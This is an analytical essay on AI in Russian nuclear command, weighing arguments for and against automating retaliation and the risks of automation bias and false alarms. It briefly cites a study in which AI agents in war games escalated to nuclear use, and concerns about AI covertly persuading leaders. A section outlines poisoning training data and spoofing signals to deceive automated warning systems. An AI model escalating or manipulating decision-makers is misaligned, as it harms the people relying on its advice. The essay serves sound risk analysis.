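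According to Bendett, researchers at the defence ministry also regard the setting of goals as a human prerogative today, although they expect people to hand over more functions as AI systems grow. Some of them argue that a neural network learns only from what experts know and what official documents and manuals contain, whereas a commander draws on a whole life's experience, which "does not fit into any computer program in principle". Their description of training is out of date, since developers now train large models on a huge range of human writing. The argument about experience also has a weakness in nuclear command, because no commander has experienced a nuclear war. Leaders do have experience of dealing with other governments, which is relevant to judging whether an attack is deliberate and whether the attacker might stop.

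Political judgement also matters well before a launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes putting the forces on high alert as potentially destabilising, because the other side can read it as a willingness to use them, which may escalate a crisis. An alert is reversible and kills nobody, so a machine could order one under most of the other arguments for human control. If the political argument is right, a machine should not, because a government that raises its alert level sends a message to another government.

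The argument counts against letting a program recommend strikes, but not against letting it report facts such as how many warheads have landed. A recommendation to strike forty particular targets contains an aim even if the program's designers never stated one, because the program must have some measure of which outcome is better. Designers could reduce the problem by having the program show the best plan for each of several aims, including one in which Russia does not fire, so that leaders would at least see that they were choosing between aims.

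Gallyamov recommends collective procedures for nuclear decisions to protect against AI that influences a leader without the leader's knowledge. If Ryabikhin is right that a launch requires two of the three nuclear briefcases, Russia already has a similar procedure. A second person adds little protection when both look at the same misleading screen, but the two may still disagree about what Russia should do even if they agree about what the screen shows.

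The political argument has one large gap. Leaders could make the decision in advance, while they have time to think, and leave a machine to carry it out if certain conditions arise. People would still have chosen the aim. The objection would have to be that the leaders might reasonably choose differently at the time. That is plausible for a single warhead, which Ryabikhin points out could result from an accident, but harder to defend for an attack by hundreds of missiles that has already killed the leaders.

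## Arguments for moving automation closer to launch

The best reason to leave part of a nuclear response to a machine is that the people who should order it may be dead. No Russian author known abroad sets out this case in full, but many of its parts are scattered through the literature. In its strongest form it has six premises:

1. Deterrence works only if an attacker expects certain retaliation. Russian authors assert this. Stefanovich reports that, for the foreign ministry, strategic stability rests on being able to strike an enemy and assure retaliation.
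2. An opponent's AI could help it find Russia's launchers or disable the command system. Russian authors assert this too, usually about the United States.
3. People might then be too slow to respond, or dead. Russian authors write about the shortage of time, but mostly as a danger and seldom as a reason to replace anybody.
4. No safer measure would make retaliation certain enough, such as hiding launchers better or letting more officers fire. The reader has to supply this.
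5. A machine would keep working under an attack that stopped people from responding. The reader has to supply this as well, although Stefanovich comes close when he calls automatic retaliation feasible.
6. The machine would prevent more wars than it started by mistake. This, too, is left to the reader.

If all six premises are true, Russia should let machines prepare or carry out more of its response. Preparing a response is a much smaller step than carrying it out. The argument for letting a machine fire missiles depends on all six premises. The argument for letting software move launchers out of danger depends only on the first three, because a needless move wastes fuel and may worry the other side but kills nobody.

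### What an opponent's AI might do

Russia has particular reasons to worry about its ability to retaliate. According to Ryabikhin, Russia's conventional forces decayed after the Soviet Union broke up, and the leadership came to treat nuclear deterrence as the cornerstone of security policy. The warning system was in poor shape at the same time, with several of its radars now in other countries and most of its satellites at or near the end of their working lives.

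Experts cited in the European Leadership Network bibliography fear that AI-controlled swarms of American cruise missiles could attack Russia's nuclear forces, flying extremely low and regrouping on the way. Puranen and Kukkola found a broader claim in Russian journals, that AI could make possible both disarming strikes, which destroy the weapons, and decapitating strikes, which kill the leadership. American officers have similar worries about submarines. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that an AI system able to reliably locate submerged missile submarines could erode a country's confidence that it could retaliate.

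A disarming strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose Russia has hidden 100 mobile launchers in its forests and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. On average ten would survive, and the chance that none would is roughly 1 in 38,000. If better AI raised the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher to 99%, only one would survive on average, and the attacker would have a 37% chance of destroying them all. Most of the increase in the chance of destroying the whole force therefore comes from the last few percentage points. The calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If they all shared a flaw in their camouflage, a neural network that learned to spot it might expose the whole force.

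SIPRI's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) concluded that the technology might not yet allow nuclear powers to threaten one another's ability to retaliate. That would require further advances in AI and major progress in sensors and power sources. AI has advanced enormously since then, but a program still cannot find a launcher that no sensor has detected. SIPRI also expected the hunted side to respond by jamming communications, misleading sensors or corrupting the enemy's training data. Decoy launchers would be another defence, and a far less dangerous one than automatic fire, so the fourth premise is hard to accept for launchers.

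The threat to command is harder to dismiss, because there are fewer command posts than launchers, and surviving launchers are useless if no order reaches them. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich (2025) considers possible strikes on the systems that control nuclear forces, on the ground and in space, to be the greatest threat of all, though he adds that these systems are well protected, including against cyberattack. According to the European Leadership Network bibliography, other authors, from the Strategic Rocket Forces and the Combined Arms Academy, expect the main contest in a future war to be between the two sides' systems for intelligence, command and strikes.

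The threat of losing launchers and the threat of losing the leadership call for different automated systems. A system that fired on warning could save launchers from destruction, but it would have to rely on the warning sensors. A system that waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership would have far fewer occasions to fire by mistake, but it would only replace the dead leaders and would save no launchers. Waiting is therefore enough to address decapitation, but it helps little against swarms of cruise missiles hunting for launchers. An argument for "automating retaliation" needs to specify which system it means.

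### How far the authors go

Protasov, Shirmanov and Radomanov, researchers for the defence ministry, see two ways AI could change deterrence. It could lead to a "universal" deterrence and absolute strategic stability, or to an "illusory assured superiority", which would make unintended escalation more likely. Their argument apparently comes from the November 2023 issue of *Voennaya Mysl*, and foreign readers know it through the European Leadership Network bibliography. Protasov is probably the reserve colonel of that name who co-wrote a 2019 article on strategic deterrence in the same journal, which Massicot (2021) reviewed with several others in *Lengthening the bridge*.

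The bibliography's summary is too short to show how AI would bring about either result. Universal deterrence would presumably require every nuclear power to be so well informed and protected that none could hope to gain by striking first. The illusion could arise if, for example, an attacker's software estimated that a strike would destroy 99 of Russia's 100 launchers, when the true figure was 90. The attacker would prepare its missile defences for one surviving launcher and face ten. AI might well make this kind of error, because its training data would include only launchers that somebody had found.

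An automatic response would do little to correct such an illusion, because an attacker who overrated its own AI would probably also overrate its ability to disable the automatic system. Showing that the missiles can survive, for example by moving launchers in exercises and letting foreign satellites lose track of them, might work better. Nothing in the summary suggests that Protasov and his colleagues recommend automatic launch.

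Andrey Kokoshin, a former deputy defence minister, wants AI to reduce the "fog of war", the uncertainty in which commanders act. According to the bibliography, he thinks AI should give them a clear view of the political, military and tactical situation even during active cyber warfare. This is an argument for better-informed commanders, and it might even weaken the case for an automated response, because leaders who can see what is happening have less need for a system that acts without them. Puranen and Kukkola cite a 2020 article of his and one by another author for the view that AI is both a tool of deterrence and a threat to it.

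Galkin and Stepanov published an article on the security of AI in military systems in *Voennaya Mysl* in April 2021. It is known mainly through Puranen and Kukkola, who cite it alongside other works, so it is hard to tell which claims are Galkin and Stepanov's. One group of these works says that autonomous combat robots will take 10 to 15 years to develop. Another says that AI affects strategic stability through nuclear command, early warning, missile defence and cyber warfare, and that it creates opportunities to exploit a competitor's weaknesses. Puranen and Kukkola do not attribute any proposal for automatic launch to Galkin and Stepanov.

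Authors who write about the shortage of time also stop well short of proposing launch by machine. The European Leadership Network bibliography quotes military authors who argue that the growing pace of war makes it urgent to use "the available automated systems" to improve "the quality and efficiency of the decisions" of command authorities. Kozyulin (2026), a researcher at the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, lists time pressure as a threat in the slides *Military Artificial Intelligence*, along with the outsourcing of command and intelligence work to machines.

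Kozyulin's conclusions on autonomous weapons allow looser human control than the Russian statements on nuclear launch do. He writes that a human keeps control, "possibly indirect", that each state chooses the form of control, and that operators must be able to stop a combat task in an emergency. He does not apply these conclusions to nuclear missiles, and they would be poor rules for them. Indirect control could mean no more than a veto, and an emergency stop is useless once a ballistic missile has been launched.

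Stefanovich goes furthest. He wants machine learning to support decisions in nuclear command, such as by helping to move forces out of the way of an attack and plan retaliation. He also writes that fully automating a retaliatory nuclear strike is "technologically feasible", and that giving machines advance authority to launch "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates rapidly.

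This is a forecast, not a recommendation. The word "return" fits the history because Soviet planners had discussed a fully automatic mode. Calling such a system feasible claims little, since engineers could have built a device decades ago that fired when certain sensors tripped and certain lines went dead. The difficulty is making one that fires after every real attack and never at any other time, and Stefanovich does not claim that anybody can do this.

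Some of the deterioration Stefanovich had in mind seems to have happened. In his 2025 article, he describes the collapse of arms control and calls the present situation most dangerous, but he still does not call for automatic launch. He proposes that countries state publicly which uses of new technology they will never accept, that experts agree on a common vocabulary, and that armed forces be more open about how they use decision support in early warning.

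In the article, Stefanovich criticises the United States for trying to impose its views on "meaningful human control" of AI, above all in nuclear command. He calls this rather cynical, because the United States is itself interested in using AI in the nuclear field and hires private companies to build it. He objects to American pressure in a very sensitive area, but he does not argue that people should give up control.

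He also explains that a country may see almost any of an opponent's new strategic systems as an attempt to gain a unilateral advantage. American missile defences led Russia to develop new delivery vehicles for nuclear weapons, and the United States then used these to justify developing its own arsenal. The same could happen with AI in nuclear command. Saltini warns that fear of falling behind might push the nuclear powers into a race to adopt it.

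### The Perimeter precedent

Of these writers, only Stefanovich cites Perimeter, the Soviet system of command rockets. He treats it as one more channel for commanding the nuclear forces, and regards launch without people as only theoretically possible because a human always remains in the chain. Bendett, quoted by Fox News, points to a situation in which Russia's political leaders are incapacitated and cannot make crucial decisions. He takes Perimeter's survival as a sign that Russia prefers semi-automatic systems to fully automatic ones. That inference is not very strong, since a state may keep an old system because it works and a new one would be expensive. Perimeter is a much better precedent for the first three premises than for the rest, because Soviet planners feared decapitation enough to build a system against it but still left the last step to a crew in a reserve command post.

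Crewed reserve command posts also pose a problem for the fourth premise. If an attacker had an 80% chance of destroying each of ten posts, at least one would survive about 89% of the time, and its officers could retaliate without any automatic launch. Each additional post would add the risk that its crew might fire without good reason, but a planner who wanted more certainty could add many more posts before having to remove their crews.

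### The missing advocate

The two main surveys of this literature report no Russian military author who openly argues for launching nuclear missiles without human involvement. They are Shakirov's bibliography for the European Leadership Network, which covers military and international relations journals, and the study by Puranen and Kukkola, which also covers official documents and news articles.

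Neither survey looked specifically for an author who favoured automatic launch. Both also rely on open publications, and an officer who held that view would have good reasons to argue for it in secret, because doing so openly would contradict the defence ministry's public position, perhaps in the ministry's own journal. The absence of an open advocate is fairly good evidence of what Russian officers will argue in public, but much weaker evidence of what they say to one another.

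For comparison, two American deterrence experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have made the argument openly. In *America Needs a Dead Hand*, they argue that the United States designed its nuclear command system when Soviet missiles had to fly from deep inside Soviet territory. They write that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI now leave much less time, and that the system may be too slow for the president to make a considered decision and send out orders. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, describes their solution as giving AI control over the launch button. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected the idea within weeks.

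Lowther and McGiffin argue for automation because time is short, an argument Russian authors hardly ever make. They fear Russian and Chinese weapons, while Russian authors fear American ones. Writers on each side can therefore cite the other side's weapons, and perhaps soon its articles, as reasons for automating faster.

### Deceiving the machine

An automatic response would give a country's enemies, and anyone else who wanted a war, a new system to deceive. SIPRI writes that an opponent could poison a warning system's training data, or forge realistic audio or video orders that trick the people operating nuclear weapons into launching them or into not responding to an attack. Such forgeries took some skill in 2019 and are easy to produce now, although a fake voice would still lack the authentication codes of a launch order.

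A machine that fired on warning would be much easier to fool than one that waited for explosions and a loss of contact, because it would act on sensor data alone. But an enemy would not need to deceive the second kind to make it fire wrongly. If terrorists set off a nuclear bomb in Moscow that killed the leadership and destroyed the General Staff, the machine would detect the explosion and the loss of contact and fire at a country that had done nothing. A human crew might wait, wondering why there had been only one explosion.

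The designers could require more explosions before the machine fired, but if it needed ten, an attacker who could kill the leadership with nine warheads would not set it off. If it needed only two, two accidents or two terrorist bombs might be enough. Any number would be a compromise between firing wrongly and failing to fire, and the designers would have to choose it with no real case to guide them. They would also have to keep it secret from the enemy.

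Deception could also stop the machine from firing, which undermines the fifth premise. A device that launches only after losing contact with the General Staff has to detect whether it is still in contact. An attacker who had stolen the right codes could destroy the General Staff and keep sending the signal that it was still operating. The device would then not launch when Russia needed it to, and nobody would be left at the General Staff to detect the deception.

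People can be deceived too, and an underground crew with dead telephone lines may not be able to check much. But an attacker would have to fool several people, who are less likely than identical machines to make the same mistake. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, asks how non-nuclear states and non-state groups might use AI to put pressure on nuclear powers. An automatic response would make this easier, because a group without missiles could try to trigger a launch by a nuclear power.

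The sixth premise depends on how often the machine would fire by mistake. Suppose the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack on Russia is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the chance of the machine firing by mistake is 1 in 10,000. If both wars would be equally bad, the machine has to prevent at least a tenth of the attacks to avoid doing more harm than good. But Russia can already retaliate without it, and an attacker willing to accept a 90% chance of retaliation is unlikely to be deterred if the machine raises that chance to 99%. Nobody knows the true figures, but the machine would have to be extremely reliable to be worth having.

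### Striking before the machine can respond

The other main objection is that an opponent may strike earlier because it fears the automated system. Kozyulin defines crisis stability as a situation in which, even in a crisis, neither side has a serious opportunity or incentive to strike first. An automatic response could strengthen or weaken this stability.

Suppose American leaders in a crisis put the damage from a full Russian strike at 100, and the damage from a weakened Russian retaliation after an American first strike at 60. Striking first looks better to them once they think a Russian attack is more than 60% likely. If an automatic system made retaliation nearly complete, raising the damage after an American first strike to 90, they would have to be more than 90% sure that Russia was about to attack. A machine that only retaliates, and that everyone believes would work, therefore makes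 a first strike less tempting, as its supporters would expect.

The benefit disappears if the Americans believe they can disable the machine. The damage they expect from striking first would fall back to 60, or lower if the Russian forces had come to depend on the machine. If they had a secret way into the system, they might also prefer to use it early in a crisis, because the weakness in the software could be repaired while they waited.

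If a machine could fire on warning, the Americans would have to fear an error in the Russian software as well as a decision by the Russian president. They might accept that risk in a quiet year, but in a crisis, with aircraft in the air and submarines leaving port, they would know that the software was receiving far more signals that it might misread.

Switching on an automatic system would also be dangerous. In the known chain of command, the leadership has to send a preliminary command before anyone can launch. If the automatic system also stayed off in peacetime, activating it would make a later decapitating strike much less useful. An opponent who was already considering such a strike and detected the preparations would have only a short time to carry it out. Leaving the system on permanently would remove the pressure to strike quickly, but it would expose Russia to the constant risk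 of a mistaken launch.

Russia and the United States might both automate. In his slides, Kozyulin recalls how railways, the telegraph, conscription and mobilisation plans inspired the general staffs of Europe before the First World War, and he presents this as part of the slide into that war. Software could produce a similar slide, but faster. If a Russian program raised the alert level because American forces were moving, and an American program moved forces because the Russian alert level had risen, each program's response would keep reinforcing the other's. Officers could end this with a telephone call, as long as they still had the authority to overrule the software.

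## Whether speed and machine advice leave a real human decision

Almost every Russian author who writes about nuclear command would let officers overrule the software. In 2021, for example, experts at a defence ministry research centre wanted AI to analyse the changing political and military situation in support of decisions on using strategic nuclear forces, while "leaving the final decision-making power to the relevant officials". Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, quotes the statement from Shakirov's bibliography. But officials may be unable to use this power if they have no time to think or if everything they know about the attack comes from the machine.

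### The time budget

Supporters of faster analysis expect it to give leaders more time. Saltini reports that American and Soviet designers automated part of early warning so that officials could deliberate longer on a retaliatory strike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* makes the same argument for using AI on satellite and radar data. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that recognising a launch sooner could "buy back time" and let leaders reason slowly. Horowitz also warns that AI could instead speed up the whole war and push leaders towards snap judgements. Zatsepina thinks the second outcome is more likely.

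Estimates of the time available differ widely. In 2019 Anatoly Nestechuk, a commander in the Aerospace Forces, said Russia's leaders would have tens of minutes to decide on a response, according to Sputnik's *How Long It Would Take Russia to Respond to Potential Nuclear Attack* (2019). Postol (2024), in *A Potential Path to an Accident Involving Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*, gives them seven or eight minutes of radar warning against submarine missiles, a third to a quarter of what American leaders would have. If radar were the first to detect an attack, according to Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022), just over 10 minutes would remain before impact for a missile from a submarine near Norway, and about 17 for one from Wyoming.

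The radar figures are times until impact, and other people need much of that time before and after the leader decides. Russia does not publish how much they need, so the following figures are assumptions:

- duty officers take four minutes to assess the alarm;
- setting up the conference call and briefing the leaders takes another four;
- sending the orders and getting the missiles away before the warheads land takes six.

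These steps take 14 minutes. Suppose also that a satellite detects a launch two minutes into a 30-minute flight, and that a machine can cut the assessment from four minutes to one.

| Attack | Minutes to impact at detection | Left for the decision, with officers assessing | Left for the decision, with a machine assessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an American silo, detected by satellite | 28 | 14 | 17 |
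| From Wyoming, detected by radar only | 17 | 3 | 6 |
| From a submarine near Norway, detected by radar only | 10 | None (4 minutes short) | None (1 minute short) |

The machine saves three minutes each time. That matters little to a leader who already has 14 minutes, but it doubles the time for a leader who has only three, and this is the strongest argument for AI in missile warning. The machine doesn't help against the submarine, because the call and the orders take up the whole ten minutes and even an instant assessment would leave no time for a decision. Russia could then fire before impact only by shortening those steps or by authorizing lower officials in advance to make the decision, a possibility Washington Monthly mentions.

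A working satellite would help much more than the machine. For the missile from Wyoming, it adds 11 minutes, nearly four times what the machine's faster assessment saves. This difference is important for Russia because it has so few working warning satellites.

A faster assessment can also save time at a step that is not holding up the decision. According to the network-planning study of 1967, only the longest route through a set of tasks determines when the job is finished. Suppose a satellite detects a missile 28 minutes before impact, but the leaders will not decide until radar confirms it. The radar data arrives at 17 minutes, and officers finish assessing it at 13. The leaders must decide by six minutes before impact, so they have seven minutes. If a machine assessed the satellite data, the leaders would be on the line at 23 minutes instead of 20, but they would still have to wait for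 the radar assessment and would still have seven minutes. If the machine saved the same three minutes on the radar data, they would have ten.

The minutes a machine saves give the leaders longer to decide only if the procedure counts their deadline back from the expected impact. If it counts forward from the briefing, they just decide earlier, which can be worse than having no machine. Suppose the leaders have five minutes from joining the call, and the satellite's alarm is false. If officers assess the alarm, the leaders join 20 minutes before the supposed impact and decide 15 minutes before it. By then any missiles from Wyoming should have been within radar range for two minutes, so an empty radar screen can reveal the mistake. If a machine assesses it, the leaders join at 23 minutes and decide at 18, a minute before the radars could have detected anything.

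Zatsepina quotes Putin as saying in 2021 that success in military decisions depends directly on speed and accuracy. He was calling for decision support for commanders at all levels, especially the tactical level, where whoever decides first may win the fight. A president considering retaliation, however, gains nothing by deciding before the last safe moment, since any information that arrives while waiting can only help. Speed is therefore useful in assessing the situation and sending the order, but not in deciding whether to retaliate.

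A machine that gives the leader more time to decide could also make a dangerous plan more attractive. If the leader has only three minutes, planners might dismiss launch on warning as unworkable and invest in missiles that can survive an attack. With six minutes, launch on warning begins to look practicable, and they might come to rely on it. The Carnegie Endowment article of March 2015 calls it the riskiest of the options, because an error or malfunction could trigger a catastrophe.

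Exercises could settle much of the dispute about time. The General Staff could run the same simulated alarm with and without the software, and record when the leaders join the call, when they decide and what they do in between. If they use the three minutes to ask the radar stations for confirmation, they have gained time to deliberate, but if they simply decide three minutes earlier, the software has only sped up the process. The opponent's reaction is harder to test, and it matters because an enemy could move its submarines closer and shorten the warning by more than three minutes.

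### Judging only by what the machine shows

More time does little to help a leader who has nothing to check the machine's output against. Stefanovich expects people to stay in the chain of assessment, decision and launch, but warns that "they may rely solely on 'machine' data". He calls this scenario "much more threatening", apparently compared with removing people from the chain.

An officer could end up in this position without being careless. If the only screen in the command post shows the program's conclusions, training will not help, because the officer has nothing to check them against. The officer needs a separate source of information, such as a telephone line to the radar station. Another officer might have that line but never use it because the program has always been right. This is automation bias, which training may reduce.

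In his 2025 article, Stefanovich cites Israel's use of the Lavender software to designate targets in Gaza as an example of people approving an AI-assisted system's suggestions. He thinks AI blurs human responsibility for the use of lethal weapons. He also expects people to understand AI's limits better as they use it more, and thinks they have already learned some of this from using language models and image generators. That is plausible for a chatbot, since users can often catch its mistakes. Officers working with a missile warning network would learn from its false alarms, but they would have no way of learning how it behaves in a real attack.

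Kovalev's *Implementation of Autonomous Digital Platforms in the Military Sphere* (2025) considers the options a commander chooses from as well as the data. Kovalev, who works at a state academy for public administration in St Petersburg, sees AI moving from an auxiliary role to drafting the scenarios on which people base their decisions. In the most automated processes, the operator only sets the initial goals and analyses the results. Kovalev insists that the human role must not be nominal and that the operator must always be able to monitor the system, interpret its decision and, if necessary, correct it.

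Kovalev's own account suggests that many systems would fail this standard. He writes that operators often cannot reproduce or interpret a system's final decision, and that with some attack drones they can do little more than set the starting parameters. He wants developers to make transparency, traceable decisions and understandable interfaces their main tasks. A military that applied his standard would have to keep some systems out of service until developers had done this, though he does not draw that conclusion.

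Suppose a staff could work out 20 responses to an attack, and a program shows the president the three it ranks highest. The president chooses freely among those three, but the program has already rejected the other 17. If one of the 17 was to wait for radar confirmation, the president may never consider it. The program could also favour a certain type of response. Zatsepina cites a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents in simulated war games tended to escalate, and in some cases used nuclear weapons. Developers have replaced those models several times since, so the study is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows that a program can favour some responses without its users asking for that.

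Kovalev also claims that people often treat the output of digital platforms as the only acceptable source of truth, and that the platforms' opacity weakens critical thinking. He is writing about military and civilian management in general, not nuclear forces. He reviews other people's work and does not test anyone himself, so his claim about critical thinking is plausible but still needs evidence.

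Gallyamov worries that a program could manipulate the leader. His study of American nuclear policy, known abroad mainly through its abstract, covers "personalized persuasion algorithms". The abstract puts the effectiveness of AI influence on emotional decisions at 42.3%, but the figure is hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't give the task or the comparison behind it. Such manipulation differs from automation bias, in which people place too much trust in a machine that isn't designed to mislead them. It also weakens Gallyamov's remedy of collective decisions, because a program could use different arguments to bring each of three officials to the same conclusion, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

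Governments lack agreed terms for these distinctions. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity on what states mean by "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" or "meaningful human control". Saltini's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) adds that there is no simple way to verify that people have the final say in another country's nuclear decisions. Even an inspector who confirmed that an officer has to press a button could hardly confirm that the officer thinks before doing so.

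### How people treat machine advice

Psychologists have tested automation bias, though not in nuclear command posts. Horowitz cites experiments that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. People who had a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people who had none. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its recommendations even when those contradicted their training and other indicators that were always correct.

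The result about the other indicators is the most worrying for missile warning, because officers may follow the machine even when they have a second, accurate source. Horowitz also mentions American Patriot missile crews who hit friendly forces in 2003 because they had false confidence in their system's identification of friend and foe. These crews were trained soldiers in a real war, but a few accidents cannot show how often crews follow a wrong identification.

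In a 2024 study of national security decisions, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tended to be overconfident in it, which made automation bias more likely, while those with more were less prone to the problem. The findings are encouraging for the Russian academies that want to train officers to work with intelligent systems, but they also suggest that a short introductory course could do harm. The study cannot replace a test on officers who command nuclear weapons. In spring 2026, Horowitz still found no empirical basis for choosing between the rival claims about AI and nuclear stability.

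Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, too little after some failures, and, with experience, as much as its performance warrants. Trust in missile warning systems may never reach that last stage, because there are no real attacks to learn from. Horowitz suggests that slightly too little trust might be useful there, as a hedge against automation bias.

In 2023 the European Leadership Network held a workshop on nuclear crises. Scholars, analysts, defence practitioners and people from private companies took part in two tabletop exercises, talking their way through imaginary crises. They explored how a crisis might escalate or calm down when participants believed that an adversary had put AI into its nuclear command or was using AI-enhanced tools.

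Saltini reports that many participants chose traditional systems over AI for both data analysis and early warning. She links this to information overload, which may lead leaders in a crisis to fall back on simpler inputs. Participants' trust in AI also seemed to depend on what they already believed. Those inclined towards aggressive measures were more likely to accept advice to escalate, while those reluctant to escalate might disregard it. Younger participants were more inclined to trust AI's output. Saltini notes that people can often tell whether an AI system was reliable only after the crisis is over.

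The exercises prove very little, because Saltini does not report how many people took part, how old they were or how many made each choice, and describes no comparison group that went through the same crisis without AI. The participants were attending a workshop on the risks of AI, which may have made them more cautious than a duty officer would be. They also had nothing at stake. The age difference could easily be chance. If ten younger and ten older people had taken part, and seven of the younger and four of the older had trusted the machine, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

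If the age difference is real, it matters because presidents and chiefs of staff are usually much older than the officers who watch the screens. A sceptical president might think that people had checked an alarm when younger officers had only passed it on. Existing beliefs would have a more dangerous effect at the top. A leader who already expected an attack would accept a machine's warning as proof, and one who did not might ignore a correct warning. Zatsepina likewise expects a recommendation to seem authoritative under time pressure, especially if it fits existing biases.

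A proper test of whether officers defer too much to the machine would use officers who stand watch. One group would judge simulated alarms with the machine's assessment in front of them, and the other without it. In some of the alarms, the machine would be wrong and another instrument right. The organisers would have to keep the purpose secret, and repeat the test with less time to see whether haste makes officers more likely to defer to the machine. If officers without the machine recognised 90% of the false alarms and officers with it recognised 80%, about 200 officers in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference. The test would settle the question for officers but not for presidents, because there are too few presidents to test in this way.

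### How far to believe an alarm

An officer who wants to trust a warning system exactly as much as it deserves may still badly misjudge how much that is. Suppose one in 10,000 events the system has to judge is a real attack, and the rest are things like satellite launches or sunlight on clouds. If a sensor raises the alarm in 99% of real attacks and in 1% of other cases, only about 1% of alarms are real, but an officer could easily assume that 99% are.

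An alarm from the sensor has about a 1% chance of signalling a real attack. A million alerts would include 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. It would also raise false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless alerts, so only 99 of its 10,098 alarms would be real. As with guard robots and saboteurs, real attacks are so rare that even an accurate sensor raises far more false alarms than real ones.

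A second sensor can help a lot or not at all, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table shows the results for the same million alerts when an alarm counts only if both sensors raise it.

| Sensors | Real attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two that err independently | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Two that share half of their false alarms | 98 | About 5,000 | 2% |
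| Two that share every error | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |

Requiring two independent sensors to agree raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to about 50%, but misses one more attack in a hundred. If the sensors share every error, the second adds no information, although leaders would still be told that two systems had confirmed the attack. If they share half of their false alarms, the second adds very little. Satellites and radars work well together because they detect different things, so sunlight that triggers a false alarm in a satellite's infrared sensor doesn't affect a radar.

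The starting figure of one in 10,000 is invented, but American records suggest that it is not absurd. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) report that between 1977 and 1983 American officers held 43 to 255 missile display conferences a year, the first step in judging a possible attack. They held either zero or two threat assessment conferences a year, the next step, and there is no known conference of the final type, which is for an actual missile attack. If each display conference counts as an alert, one attack in 10,000 alerts would mean an attack every 39 to 233 years. People and procedures dismissed nearly every alert at the first step. In Russia, too, staff check what the equipment reports, as they did with the North Korean launch of March 2022.

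The odds that an alarm is real change in a crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, writes that people generally assume a higher risk of nuclear use during a conventional conflict. If one alert in 100 were a real attack, an alarm from a single sensor would be 50% likely to be real, even if the sensor were no better than before. But a crisis also produces more aircraft, exercises and jamming that the sensor could misread. If its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 5%, the chance that the alarm was real would drop to 17%. A leader who believes every alarm because an attack is more likely in a crisis overlooks the increased danger of a mistake.

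Combining the sensors through one AI model can cancel much of the benefit of having two. Suppose satellite and radar err independently, but the model that combines them mistakenly reports an attack in one of every 1,000 harmless alerts, whatever the sensors show. In a million alerts, the model would add about 1,000 false alarms to the 100 that the sensors produce together. The chance that an alarm is real would fall from 50% to 8%, even though the model would err only a tenth as often as either sensor.

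There is still a good argument for merging the sensor reports. A program can check whether the radar track begins where the satellite saw the launch, and at the right time. If two accidental alarms matched only one time in ten, the check would cut the false alarms from 100 to 10 and raise the chance that an alarm was real to 91%. The check needs no neural network, because the program can calculate where the missile should be from the laws of motion. Designers could keep the benefit of merging and avoid most of the risk by showing the merged result next to each sensor's own report, and by sending the individual reports to the General Staff on lines that bypass the model. Saltini (2025) also considers AI most useful in narrow functions with redundant systems and human oversight.

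Two separate models would not necessarily be independent either. Developers would have to train both on simulated attacks, and if they used the same simulator, both models would learn its mistakes. The models might then misread the same unusual event, even though one used satellite data and the other used radar data. Using different teams and simulators would reduce this risk, but the teams might still share assumptions about how the United States would attack.

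The same arithmetic applies to the officer on duty, who can act as a second sensor. An officer who uses other evidence to reject 99% of the machine's false alarms, while accepting 99% of its real ones, raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 50%. If the same officer approves half of the alarms without checking them, the chance is only 2%, the same as for two sensors that share half of their false alarms. An officer who approves every alarm leaves it at 1%. The value of keeping a person in the chain therefore depends on how often that person would reject the machine's false alarms, which makes Stefanovich's warning measurable.

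Engineers could use records that the warning system presumably keeps to test how independent the sensors are. If satellite and radar each raise a false alarm in 1% of harmless alerts and err independently, both should be wrong together about once in 10,000 alerts. Ten joint false alarms in that many alerts would be strong evidence of a common cause. The engineers could then run the same recorded alerts through a merging model and count how often it reported an attack that neither sensor had reported. This would take many years of records, and they would have to retest the model after every update.

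## How far the writing reflects systems in service

Only the Russian military could run most of these tests. Outsiders have the articles, a few interviews with officials and the work of foreign scholars who read both. How much they can learn about equipment depends on how closely articles in Russian military journals reflect the systems in service.

### Two ways to read an article

The articles may show where Russian nuclear command is heading. Some of the authors work for the institutes that advise the defence ministry. Burenok, whose April 2021 article makes the fullest case for machines in command, headed the institute that leads Russian research on military AI. Such people may well publish a harmless version of what they recommend in secret. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Russia also declared AI a priority of its next armaments programme in 2021, when many of the articles appeared.

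Alternatively, the articles may be academic proposals with only a loose tie to procurement. Academy staff need publications for their degrees and posts, and a mathematical model counts whether or not anybody builds the system. The maintenance model that was tried out on air conditioners is not known to have led to a system in any missile unit. The timing in 2021 is also ambiguous, because a state priority gives authors a reason to call ordinary automation AI, which is the habit Burenok complained about.

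For conventional command, outsiders can roughly check the writing against what troops later used. Russian military literature has long described a single automated system linking sensors, commanders and weapons, and CSIS dates work on it to the early 2000s. Two decades later, the defense ministry had many standards and a domestic operating system, Astra Linux, but no complete system for troops at the front. An earlier tactical system reportedly took part in the 2016 Kavkaz exercises and went into production by 2018, but it then failed in the field, with unreliable data links and little resistance to jamming.

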